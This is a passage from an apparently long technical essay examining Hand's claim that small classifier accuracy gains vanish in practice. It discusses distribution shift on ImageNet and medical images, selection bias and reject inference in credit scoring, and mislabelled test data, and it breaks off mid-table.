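Harder images increase μ and so lower every classifier's accuracy, but a more skilled classifier always stays ahead of a less skilled one, and its lead can grow. Suppose two classifiers have accuracies of 80% and 70%, and harder images lower the quantity inside Φ by 0.35 for both. Their accuracies fall to 68.9% and 56.9%, so the lead grows from 10 points to 12. The better classifier loses fewer points because Φ is steepest where accuracy is 50%, and its accuracy starts further from 50%.

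This may be most of the reason better networks lost less. Converting the accuracies in the table back to the scale inside Φ gives a loss of 0.36 for PNASNet and 0.31 for AlexNet, so on that scale the better network was no more robust than the older one.

The model also assumes that a single number describes a classifier's skill on both test sets, which Hand doubts. He expects part of elaborate classifiers' lead over simple ones to come from details that disappear in practice. The replication is evidence that not much of the lead came from details peculiar to the old test images, but the new images came from the same website and almost the same period.

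### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether the pattern held for larger changes. They trained thousands of classifiers and plotted each one's accuracy on a changed population against its accuracy on the original population. They applied the inverse of Φ to both axes (the probit scale) because the points then lie closer to a straight line.

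For many changes, a line fitted almost perfectly. R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line explains, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test set, 0.991 for CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on pictures from another collection, and 0.990 for pictures with artificial fog. For satellite images it was still 0.984, although the classifiers trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and the test used the region where each did worst in 2016 to 2018.

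The CIFAR-10 experiments included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and other older methods, and these fell on the same line as the neural networks. This is direct evidence against Hand's premise for these data, because the simple classifiers were no more accurate on the new pictures than their accuracy on the old ones predicted.

Changing the amount of regularization, the length of training or the number of training images moved classifiers along the line relating accuracy on the original test images to accuracy on the new ones, but not off it. Stronger regularization that lowered accuracy on the original images therefore tended to lower it on the new ones too. Friedman's advice to regularize more when conditions may change would not have helped with these shifts.

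The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to detect breast cancer that has spread, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. At a new hospital, classifiers that had been 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Their original accuracy would therefore have given that hospital almost no help in choosing among them.

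Some artificial changes also broke the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added random noise independently to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² fell to 0.44. It was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

They explain these results with a model of two equally common classes. The measurements in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the two class centres lie on opposite sides of zero. The change multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the standard deviation by γ. It also moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction, with the two classes moving opposite ways. For any linear classifier,

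Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) c,

where c is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. With d measurements, c is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.01 for 10,000 measurements. The last term is then negligible, and all linear classifiers lie close to one line.

If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, two classifiers' accuracies fall from 90% and 80% to about 81.5% and 72.2%. The more accurate classifier stays ahead, but its lead shrinks slightly, from 10 points to 9.3.

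The result assumes that the direction of change is unrelated to the classifiers' weights. That may be reasonable for photographs, but not where people respond to a classifier. In Stine's hiring example, the rearranged application form probably affected exactly the measurements with large weights. The linear relationship can also fail if the correlations among measurements change. Miller and colleagues think such a change may explain the result with independent noise.

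### Gains too large to cancel

Between 2010 and 2015, the error rate reported on ImageNet fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. A prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the classifier's five guesses. AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 points in 2012. The total improvement of nearly 25 points is far larger than most of the leads in Hand's table.

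The improvement from 2010 to 2015 looks smaller by Hand's own measure. Five arbitrary guesses among 1,000 equally common classes are all wrong 99.5% of the time, so the best method of 2010 had already achieved 74% of the 2015 method's improvement over guessing. But the 2015 method still made only one-eighth as many errors as the 2010 method.

Hand thought later gains were small partly because people choose measurements that they expect to differ between the classes, as a bank does. Pixels aren't chosen that way. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a picture shows a dog, and the useful information lies in combinations of pixels. Hand had allowed that major advances could occur and that the effects he described could be weaker in science and engineering, so the ImageNet gains limit the scope of his argument more than they contradict it.

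Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2026 study by Salaudeen and Hardt that used ImageNot, a data set built as an alternative to ImageNet. Six well-known learning methods that had improved results on ImageNet produced similar gains when the researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot. In an earlier study, Kornblith and colleagues found that 16 ImageNet models ranked in almost the same order on other image-classification tasks as on ImageNet.

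Recht and colleagues tested existing classifiers on a rebuilt test set, as happens when a bank uses an old classifier on new applicants. For ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt trained new classifiers by the same methods, as a bank does when it rebuilds its classifier. Their result suggests that researchers had found better ways of learning from images, rather than tricks that worked only on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is fairly reliable for ranking methods but not for predicting their error rates elsewhere.

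### When the more accurate classifier does worse

On some datasets, small gains on the original population come with losses on the changed one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, where "ID" (in-distribution) refers to the original population and "OOD" (out-of-distribution) to the changed one. They took ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data.

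Within nearly every network, classifiers that were slightly more accurate at the original hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations by comparing finished networks of different designs, which vary in too many other ways. They found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five further data sets, including one of scientific paper titles from different years.

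Their explanation is close to Hand's. A classifier that relies more on a misleading feature, such as the background of a photograph, can gain accuracy on the original population and lose it on the changed one. However, the classifiers on Camelyon17 were equally complex and differed mainly in how long they had trained. The remedy there would be to stop training earlier, the kind of control Friedman recommended, rather than to switch to a simpler method.

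Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that such a reversal can occur when the training data contain wrong labels, the classifier fits them all, and there are many nuisance features, which are measurements irrelevant to the true class. To reproduce the wrong labels, the classifier has to give weight to nuisance features that happen to distinguish the mislabelled cases. Even if each weight is tiny, together they can greatly reduce accuracy if the population changes.

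Suppose the relevant measurements give a case a score of +2, where a positive score means the correct class. The classifier also gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 100 independent nuisance features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their total contribution has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so it rarely changes the decision. If each nuisance feature then shifts by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the average score falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5, to −0.5. Sanyal and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear classifiers. More training data can make the problem worse because it adds more wrong labels for the classifier to fit.

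They tested the idea on satellite images in which the region was misleadingly associated with the class. When many labels were wrong and the classifiers fitted all of them, higher accuracy on the original images went with lower accuracy on new ones. Without wrong labels, higher accuracy on the original images went with higher accuracy on new ones. This positive relation also held, though more weakly, when early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller networks kept the classifiers from fitting every label.

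These conditions may be more common in lending than in image classification. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on chance, so fitting every past loan is much like fitting wrong labels. But lenders can avoid much of the danger by fitting their data less closely.

Even a large lead can reverse if the classifiers learned from different data. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet's labels with 39 vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Across all 75 models, accuracy on ImageNet explained 96% of the variation in accuracy on the rebuilt test set but only 7.5% on sketches of the same classes, where the two groups followed separate trend lines.

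ResNet-50 was 73.3% accurate on ImageNet, and CLIP RN50, a vision-language model of similar design, was 57.9% accurate. On sketches, CLIP RN50 was more accurate, at 33.2% compared with 23.5% for ResNet-50. This reversal fits Hand's view that the choice of data can matter more than the choice of classification method. Complexity has little to do with the reversal, since both models are large neural networks. *LOVM* (2023) found that the ranking of vision-language models also changes from one data set to another in ways that ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict.

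Users may also need a classifier to recognize when an image belongs to none of its classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models on this task. Their detection of such images tended to improve as ordinary accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, and to worsen beyond that. A more accurate classifier may therefore be worse at this task, which the usual test does not measure.

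### Leads of half a point

The nearly perfect linear fits include classifiers whose accuracies differ by tens of points. They are much weaker evidence about two classifiers that are almost tied, which is the case Hand had in mind.

Suppose a group of classifiers' accuracies on new images have a standard deviation of ten points. If R² is 0.996, their typical distance from the line is √0.004 × 10, or about 0.6 points, ignoring the probit scaling. The typical error in predicting the difference between two classifiers is √2 times as large, or 0.9 points. So even though the line fits almost perfectly, a classifier that leads another by half a point on the old images would do worse than it on the new ones about a quarter of the time.

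The full ImageNet results published by Recht and colleagues cover 67 classifiers, which form 2,211 pairs. In 144 pairs, the two classifiers' accuracies on the old images differed by no more than half a percentage point, and 31 of these pairs (22%) changed order on the new images. Only eight of the other 2,067 pairs changed order, and the accuracies in each of those eight differed by at most 0.8 points on the old images.

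The four best classifiers on the old images scored between 82.5% and 82.9%. On the new images, all four scored between 72.1% and 72.2%, and the former fourth came first. Lower in the ranking, a small version of PNASNet led ResNet-34 by 0.8 points on the old images but trailed it by 0.3 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, 23 of the 75 pairs of classifiers within half a point of each other changed order.

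Chance could account for many of these changes. If one of two classifiers is right and the other wrong on 10% of images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy on 10,000 images is √(0.10/10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. A classifier that is truly better by that much could easily score lower. The new CIFAR-10 test set had only 2,000 images, which makes accidental reversals more likely. The counts therefore do not show that the shift in the images, rather than chance, reversed these leads.

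Most of the small leads survived, and where one did not, there is no sign that the simpler classifier usually gained. But the rebuilt test set differs only mildly from the original, and wrong labels also make the ranking of the best classifiers less certain. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that accuracy on the original labels tracked accuracy on corrected labels less closely among the best classifiers. Someone choosing between two image classifiers half a point apart would have good reason to prefer the cheaper one, but not if the gap were as large as that between PNASNet and AlexNet.

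## Sample selection bias

The researchers who rebuilt ImageNet's test set could pay people to label any photograph they found. A bank can't do this for the applicants it turns down, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. Its training and test data come only from people it accepted, but its next classifier has to judge everyone who applies. This is sample selection bias, in which the way cases are recorded makes them differ from the target population. Zadrozny borrowed the term from econometrics in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (2004).

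Hand suspects that this bias is common and thinks that, like population drift, it makes much of the effort spent refining a classifier wasteful.

### What selection depends on

Let s be 1 if a case's class is on record and 0 if it is not. Selection is random if every case has the same chance of being on record. A bank that accepted applicants by lottery would have fewer cases to learn from, but those cases would represent all its applicants.

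If the chance of selection depends only on the recorded measurements x, then P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | x). A bank selects in this way if it always follows a scoring formula and keeps all the data the formula uses.

Selection can also depend on the class y even among cases with the same measurements, usually because the person deciding knew something that the records omit. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of bank staff who reject an applicant because of a court judgment for debt, although the bank's classifier recommended acceptance without that information. Statisticians call the missing classes in these three situations "missing completely at random", "missing at random" and "missing not at random".

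Bayes' theorem shows why the difference matters:

P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x).

If selection depends only on the measurements x, accepted applicants with given measurements default as often as all applicants with those measurements would. If selection depends on the outcome, the bank's records misstate the risk. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants with certain answers would default, and staff correctly suspect half of those 30 and turn them away. The bank accepts the other 15 and the 70 good customers, so its records show a default rate of 17.6% instead of 30%.

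### Hand's two conditions

According to Hand, selection on the measurements does no harm if three conditions hold. The classifier must model the probability of each class given the measurements, as logistic regression does, the measurements must include everything that predicts the class, and the chosen form of model must be able to represent the true relation between the measurements and the class. A classifier built in one clinic would then also work in another.

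The requirement about measurements is slightly stricter than necessary, since an unrecorded predictor distorts the recorded risks only if it also affects who is selected. The requirement about the model's form matters most where the bank has few or no cases. Suppose a bank accepts only applicants with zero or one missed payments, whose default rates are 4% and 8%. It rejects those with two or three, whose default rates would be 20% and 40%. A linear model, which adds the same risk for each missed payment, fits the accepted applicants perfectly but predicts 12% and 16% for the rejected ones. A tree predicts 8% for both rejected groups, because it cannot extend a trend beyond its training data. The linear model is more accurate here, but the tree would be more accurate if the risk stayed at 8% after the first missed payment.

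Linear discriminant analysis, Hand's standard simple classifier, lacks the protection he describes because it models how the measurements are distributed within each class, and selection on the measurements changes those distributions. Simplicity alone therefore does not protect a classifier from selection bias.

Hand thinks only "a brave person" would assert that both conditions held. In his medical example, researchers develop a diagnostic rule from the patients of one hospital or clinic. Demographic, social and economic factors influence who seeks treatment there, whom the clinic accepts, and how old and how ill those patients are. Another clinic's patients will differ in these respects, and the records are unlikely to contain every difference that matters. Hand expects the coarse features of the rule to hold at the other clinic and the fine ones to fail, but gives no data on this.

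In lending, even the measurements can differ between accepted and rejected applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public data from the American lender LendingClub, which in 2012 rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications. The recorded loan amount is what rejected applicants asked for, but for accepted applicants it may be a smaller amount set by the lender's credit department. The two groups' credit scores also come in different forms. Of the 53,367 loans issued, 8,644 ended in default. Without assumptions about the rejected applicants, the default rate among all applicants could be anything from 2% to 89%.

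### Why the average can mislead

Even a model that gives the correct class probabilities at every x can have a misleading error rate on selected cases, because its average error depends on how often each x occurs. If a bank accepts mostly applicants who are easy to classify, the error rate on accepted applicants will be lower than the rate for all applicants.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, showed this with simulated patients. They generated the classes from a known formula and used the same formula as the classifier, so no model could have done better. The classifier was 75% accurate on all patients. On patients with a recorded class, it was 63% accurate when hard cases were more likely to be recorded and 85% accurate when easy cases were. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.84 on all patients, but 0.68 and 0.91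 on the recorded patients in those two situations. In both, the predicted probabilities matched the recorded outcomes.

Selection on the outcome had nearly the opposite effect. When patients with the condition were half as likely as the others to have a recorded class, the AUC did not change, but the classifier seemed to overestimate risk. Only 61% of its positive predictions appeared to be correct, when 75% were. A hospital could therefore get an accurate AUC but misleading probabilities from the same records.

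### A comparison that selection reverses

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and the bank accepts 6,000. For a rejected applicant, an error means being wrong about what that person would have done with a loan. Classifiers A and B make these errors:

| Classifier | 6,000 accepted | 4,000 rejected | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 (4.5%) | 960 (24%) | 1,230 (12.3%) |
| B | 300 (5%) | 800 (20%) | 1,100 (11.0%) |

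The bank can observe only the errors on accepted applicants, where A leads by 0.5 percentage points. Among all applicants, B leads by 1.3 points. A's overall lead is the weighted average of its leads in the two groups:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1.3.

A's half-point lead among accepted applicants amounts to 30 cases, so B needs a lead of only 0.75 points among rejected applicants to draw level. More data on accepted applicants would make the estimate of A's lead more precise but would not reveal the reversal.

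The bank can still put limits on A's overall lead by running both classifiers on the rejected applicants and counting disagreements. If they disagree on fewer than 30, A is ahead overall whatever those applicants would have done. If they disagree on 400, A's overall lead could be anywhere from minus 3.7 to 4.3 points. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions made by people such as judges. If the decision-makers used information missing from the records, the data may only narrow an algorithm's performance to a range.

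Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, found a much larger reversal in real loans. Their lender had accepted some applicants at random, so the researchers could test classifiers on people it would normally have rejected. They compared a classifier trained only on accepted applicants with one also trained on rejected applicants, all labelled as defaulters. The second classifier had a higher AUC on accepted applicants, 0.733 against 0.730, but a much lower one on the randomly accepted applicants, 0.680 against 0.801.

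They also ranked 28 versions of another method by AUC on each group, and the correlation between the two rankings was almost exactly zero. The versions differed only in their settings, so some may have been too similar to rank reliably. But the comparison does not support the usual practice of choosing settings by performance on accepted applicants.

### Decisions that change the next data set

A classifier can create selection bias in the data used to build its successor. In Hand's white-car example, the lender had stopped lending to drivers of white cars, so it no longer had the data to detect a risk it had once known about. It could have avoided this by continuing to accept a few of these drivers at random.

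Hand saw a milder form of the same problem in Stine's hiring model. The company knew how well its employees had done, but it had presumably hired them because someone expected them to succeed. It had no outcomes for the applicants it had rejected, although the model was meant to judge applicants.

Lenders also influence the outcomes of the loans they grant because, as Gayler notes, default depends partly on how they manage the accounts. Suppose 30% of a group of customers would default if left alone, but the lender halves that rate by lowering their credit limits early. The records then show a default rate of 15%. If a new classifier leads the lender to treat these customers as fairly safe and leave their limits alone, 30% will default.

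All the outcomes are observed in this case, but under a particular policy. In his rejoinder, Hand calls this a generalization of the problem of rejected applicants: people predict what will happen if they take one action, dislike the prediction and take another.

### Learning from rejected applicants

In lending, "reject inference" means trying to work out how rejected applicants would have behaved. Hand and William Henley reviewed the methods in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993). A common method, augmentation, gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. According to *Reject inference in survival analysis by augmentation* (2010), earlier studies suggested that augmentation brought no appreciable benefit to logistic and similar models.

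Most researchers have had to test such methods on accepted applicants, and selection bias makes those tests unreliable. In their 2024 paper, Kozodoi and colleagues again used the lender's random sample. The lender, Monedo (formerly Kreditech), made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. It had accepted 39,579 applicants after scoring them, rejected 18,047 and accepted another 1,967 without scoring. Each application had 2,409 measurements. A loan counted as bad if the customer fell at least three months behind. Of the loans to applicants accepted after scoring, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those in the random sample.

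These figures cannot all describe the same population. The lender accepted 69% of the scored applicants in the data. Even if every rejected applicant were a bad risk, only 58% of the scored applicants would be bad, not 66%. The paper elsewhere gives the lender's historical acceptance rate as 20–40%, so the data may include only some of the rejected applications. The random sample is still a far better test than accepted applicants alone, but it may not match the rest of the data exactly.

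Their training method, bias-aware self-learning, adds a few rejected applicants to the training data:

1. It discards the rejected applicants who are most unlike the accepted ones, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and those most like the accepted ones, because they would add little.
2. A logistic regression trained on accepted applicants scores a random sample of the rest. The method labels only those with the highest and lowest predicted risks, and it can add more bad risks than good ones, since rejected applicants default more often.
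3. XGBoost, the boosted-tree program, learns from the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones together.
4. The process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving.

The method uses a simple classifier to guess the missing labels and a complex one to make the final predictions. Kozodoi and colleagues chose logistic regression for the labelling because its probabilities were better calibrated and it can extend trends to unfamiliar applicants.

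The table compares this method with others on the random sample. XGBoost made the final predictions in every row. The bad rate is the share of bad loans among the applicants each classifier would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | What it assumes about them | AUC | Bad rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | They behave like accepted applicants with the same measurements | 0.798 | 23.9 |
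| Label all as bad | All would default | 0.668 | 31.4 |
| Label by a fixed cut-off | A model of accepted applicants classifies them correctly | 0.803 | 24.6 |
| Parcelling: label at random within score bands | The analyst knows the default rate in each band | 0.804 | 24.0 |
| Reweight accepted applicants | Similar accepted applicants exist and behave alike | 0.804 | 23.5 |
| Two-step Heckman model | Unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution | 0.803 | 23.8 |
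| Bias-aware self-learning | The most confident guesses about them are mostly right | 0.817 | 22.1 |

Bias-aware self-learning prevents about 18 bad loans per 1,000 accepted, compared with ignoring rejected applicants. Most of the other methods make little difference. In simulations, the best results came from labelling only about 3–9% of the rejected applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data look like the whole population, but the wrong labels often reduced accuracy more than the better match improved it.

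### Correcting the test

Kozodoi and colleagues gained more by correcting the evaluation. Their Bayesian method tests a classifier on accepted and rejected applicants together. It takes each rejected applicant's default probability from the lender's past or current scoring model and draws a random label with that probability. It then calculates the performance measure and averages it over many such draws.

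Suppose classifiers A and B from the earlier example disagree on 400 rejected applicants, and B predicts that all of them will default while A predicts that all will repay. If the old model correctly gives these applicants an average default probability of 70%, B will be right on about 280 and A on about 120. B's lead of 160 outweighs A's lead of 30 among accepted applicants, so the method puts B ahead by 1.3 points overall. If the old model wrongly gave an average of 50%, A would appear to lead by 0.3 points. The correction therefore depends on the old model being roughly right about applicants whose outcomes the lender never saw.

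On the random sample, using the Bayesian method instead of testing on accepted applicants alone cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011, and in the estimated bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. In simulations, testing on accepted applicants gave an expected bad rate of about 1% when the true rate was 21%. The Bayesian method roughly halved the error, though its estimates were still well off. It also did better than ignoring rejected applicants when the researchers badly corrupted the old model's probabilities.

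The researchers estimated profits by simulating loans averaging $375 at 17.33% interest. If the lender loses half of what each defaulter owes, better training is worth $2.97 per loan, which matches the method's advantage over reweighting. By the same formula, its advantage over ignoring rejected applicants would be about $3.89. Better evaluation is worth $29.27 per loan when the lender uses it to decide what share of applicants to accept.

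Kozodoi and colleagues describe the $29.27 as an eight percent improvement in profit, but it is about eight percent of the amount lent. It also exceeds the largest gain they report elsewhere, 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan, so the exact amount is doubtful. Even 5.67 cents is well above the largest gain they report from better training, 2.07 cents per dollar. The gain from evaluation comes from choosing how many applicants to accept, so it does not show how much a lender would earn by choosing a better classifier.

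### Modelling the selection itself

Hand mentions James Heckman's 1979 method as one remedy, which allows selection to depend on unrecorded factors. The first step models an applicant's chance of acceptance as Φ(t), where t is the applicant's score in the model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second step predicts the outcome, using the ratio φ(t)/Φ(t) as an extra variable, where φ is the normal density.

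The ratio is 0.80 for an applicant with a 50% chance of acceptance and 0.11 for one with a 95% chance. If the bank accepted someone despite a doubtful record, that person probably had something in their favour that the records omit, so the model makes a larger adjustment for them. The adjustment is the right size only if the unrecorded influences on acceptance and default follow a joint normal distribution, which nobody can check for rejected applicants.

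In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the Heckman model did very badly when acceptance depended only on recorded measurements. It beat their own method once staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions because of an unrecorded factor. A lender therefore needs to know how it made past decisions before choosing a correction.

Another approach relies on a variable that predicts default but has no influence on acceptance once the outcome and the other measurements are known. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, explains that lenders rarely have one because they use any measurement that helps predict default when deciding whom to accept, which disqualifies it. Bücker found no usable variable in either of two credit-scoring applications. Even a valid one provides little information about the missing outcomes if it predicts default only weakly.

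The Heckman results also bear on Hand's preference for simple classifiers. When Kozodoi and colleagues used a probit model, a close relative of logistic regression, for the second step, the bad rate on the random sample was 30.3%, compared with 23.8% for XGBoost. The more complex classifier still did better despite the biased training data, though the probit model used only 61 measurements and XGBoost used all of them.

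### Laboratory tests that nobody orders

Corbin and colleagues studied a clinical system that would look worse if it succeeded. They used Stanford hospital records to train three neural networks to predict whether common blood tests for hematocrit, troponin I and sodium would give abnormal results. They trained each network on 40,000 tests ordered between 2015 and 2018, and used 10,000 from 2020 for the final evaluation.

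They then simulated a system that advises doctors not to order a test when the network is confident of the result. If doctors follow the advice, the easiest cases are never tested, so their true class is never recorded. The network's AUC on the remaining tests was up to 20% below its true value. A hospital might wrongly conclude that the network had deteriorated and switch it off.

As a remedy, Corbin and colleagues propose withholding some alerts at random. If the system withholds 5% of 1,000 alerts, doctors order those 50 tests as usual, and each result counts 20 times in the evaluation. Tests that would not have triggered an alert count once. Corbin and colleagues exclude tests that doctors ordered despite an alert, because the doctors may have had reasons missing from the records. In the simulations, the weighted AUC matched the true value on average, but it became less precise as the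 system withheld fewer alerts.

This weighting is reliable because the hospital sets the probability of withholding an alert. A lender working from old records must estimate each applicant's chance of acceptance, and weighting cannot represent applicants who had no chance. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines weights with predicted outcomes, a "doubly robust" approach that can tolerate errors in one of the two. The approach still assumes that selection depends only on recorded measurements. When Kozodoi and colleagues adapted a doubly robust method to their loans, its typical error in estimating the bad rate was 11.7 points, much larger than the error from using accepted applicants alone.

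Random selection needs the weakest assumptions about unseen cases, but the harm it can cause varies. Withholding an alert may lead to an unnecessary blood test, whereas two-thirds of Monedo's randomly granted loans went bad. Some medical decisions are too serious to randomize just to test a classifier. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes doctors can observe. It uses standard measures for patients whose outcomes are certain. For the others, it relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened, so that part of the evaluation depends on how accurate the guesses are.

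## Wrong labels, movable class definitions and unknown costs

A lender with a recorded outcome for every application could still build its classifier for the wrong problem. Some of those outcomes may be wrong, the definition of default may change, and the lender may not know how much each kind of mistake costs. Hand thinks these uncertainties, like drift and selection bias, can make a small lead in accuracy irrelevant.

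### How wrong labels move the threshold

Suppose that, whatever the measurements, a share δ of the cases in each of two classes carries the other class's label. If p(1) and p(2) are the true class probabilities for a case, a classifier trained on these labels learns the apparent probability

p*(1) = (1 − δ)p(1) + δp(2).

Let r be the true odds, p(1)/p(2), and let ε = δ/(1 − δ). Dividing p*(1) by the matching expression for class 2 gives Hand's formula for the apparent odds:

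r* = (r + ε) / (εr + 1).

The errors pull the odds towards 1, so likely cases look less likely and unlikely ones look more likely.

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, so that ε = 1/9. The user wants to assign a case to class 1 only if its odds exceed 4, because a wrong assignment to class 1 costs four times as much as the opposite mistake. The apparent odds exceed 4 only if

r + 1/9 > 4(r/9 + 1), which means r > 7.

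A user who doesn't suspect the errors therefore requires a probability of 87.5% instead of 80%, and assigns every case in between to the wrong class for those costs. A user who knew δ could lower the odds threshold to 37/13, or about 2.8, and make the same decisions as with correct labels.

If both mistakes have the same cost, the threshold is 1. The problem then disappears as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, because the apparent odds exceed 1 exactly when the true odds do. Error rate weights both mistakes equally, so comparing classifiers by error rate can't reveal this kind of damage.

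Mistakes in lending have very unequal costs. If accepting a defaulter costs ten times as much as refusing a good customer, the lender should decline anyone whose odds of default exceed 0.10. But when 10% of labels are wrong, the apparent odds never fall below 0.11, so the lender would decline everybody. With 1% of labels wrong, the lender would decline applicants whose true odds exceed 0.09, which is close to the correct threshold of 0.10.

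The shifted threshold affects simple and elaborate classifiers alike, so Hand's case for simple ones depends on a second effect. Labelling errors shrink the differences in odds between cases, which makes the boundary between the classes harder to locate, and its estimated position varies more from sample to sample. Hand therefore expects the finer terms of a complicated model to be very inaccurate. More training data would reduce this second effect but would not move the threshold back.

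Friedman replied that statisticians already know how to handle badly measured outcomes by choosing a loss function (the penalty that training tries to minimize) that limits the influence of extreme cases. Suppose a classifier gives a score of +5 to a positive case mislabelled as −1. The exponential loss used by AdaBoost, an early boosting method, is e⁵, or about 148. Squared error is 36, the support vector machine's loss is 6 and the logistic loss is about 5, so a few wrong labels distort AdaBoost far more than logistic regression. Friedman expects linear discriminant analysis, Hand's standard simple classifier, to do badly too, because a few mislabelled cases at the extremes can distort its estimate of how the measurements vary together.

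Hand replied that these tools are fine for people who suspect errors, but that he was concerned with people who use a standard method without suspecting any. This only partly answers the objection, since logistic regression is a standard method and its users get its robustness even if they don't suspect errors. But a robust loss does not restore the true odds. With plenty of data, a flexible model trained with the logistic loss still learns the apparent odds, and a user with unequal costs still applies the wrong threshold.

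### Wrong labels in the test data

Wrong test labels affect the measured lead even if both classifiers learned from perfect data. When two classifiers disagree in a two-class problem, a wrong label gives the credit to the one that made the mistake. With random errors at rate δ, the expected lead is

measured lead = (1 − 2δ) × true lead.

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a true lead of 1 percentage point appears as 0.8 points. Random labelling errors therefore make the better classifier's lead look smaller than it is, whereas Hand warns that such leads are exaggerated.

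Systematic labeling errors can reverse the ranking of two classifiers, because a classifier can learn to repeat them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test labels are wrong in a predictable way. Classifier A reproduces 80 of the wrong labels and classifier B reproduces 20, and they do equally well on the other 9,900 cases. A is then 0.6 percentage points more accurate than B when scored against the recorded labels, but 0.6 points less accurate when scored against the true ones.

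Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged case sent for review. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for quick sketches. For ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images. Experts then checked a sample of the images that the algorithm had not flagged and judged 16% of their labels wrong, which suggests that the share of wrong labels in ImageNet is closer to 20%.

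Correcting the errors that Northcutt and colleagues had found left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models essentially unchanged. But the ranking changed drastically on the small subset of images where the workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, the large network NASNet fell from first with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce systematic labelling errors more closely, and that smaller models may be better where labels are noisier.

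The subset may favour some models, so this may be weaker support for Hand than it looks. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to find suspicious ImageNet labels, and included an image in the subset only if the workers preferred the label the algorithm suggested. Models that make predictions similar to ResNet-50's therefore had an advantage, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took the top two places.

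Northcutt and colleagues also estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. By their own formula, ResNet-18 would then have to lead on those images by about ten times as much as it trails on the rest. It normally trails by about six points, so it would need a lead of about 60 points over ResNet-50, which ranks just behind it on the mislabelled images. The share at which ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 is therefore probably much higher than 9%.

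### Relabelling ImageNet

Two other projects relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 test images more thoroughly. *Are we done with ImageNet?* allowed several correct labels per image and found that later gains were partly in predicting the original labels rather than the correct ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of its models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

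Most ImageNet photographs labelled "desktop computer" also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes too. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time, so they must have learned which of the valid labels was usually the original one.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators and had them relabel the images from scratch, with suggestions from several models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. The table compares three models trained on ImageNet's labels with three SigLIP models, which learned from images paired with text. The last column covers the 2,763 images whose single valid label differs from the original one.

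| Model | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | Where the original was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 35.6 |
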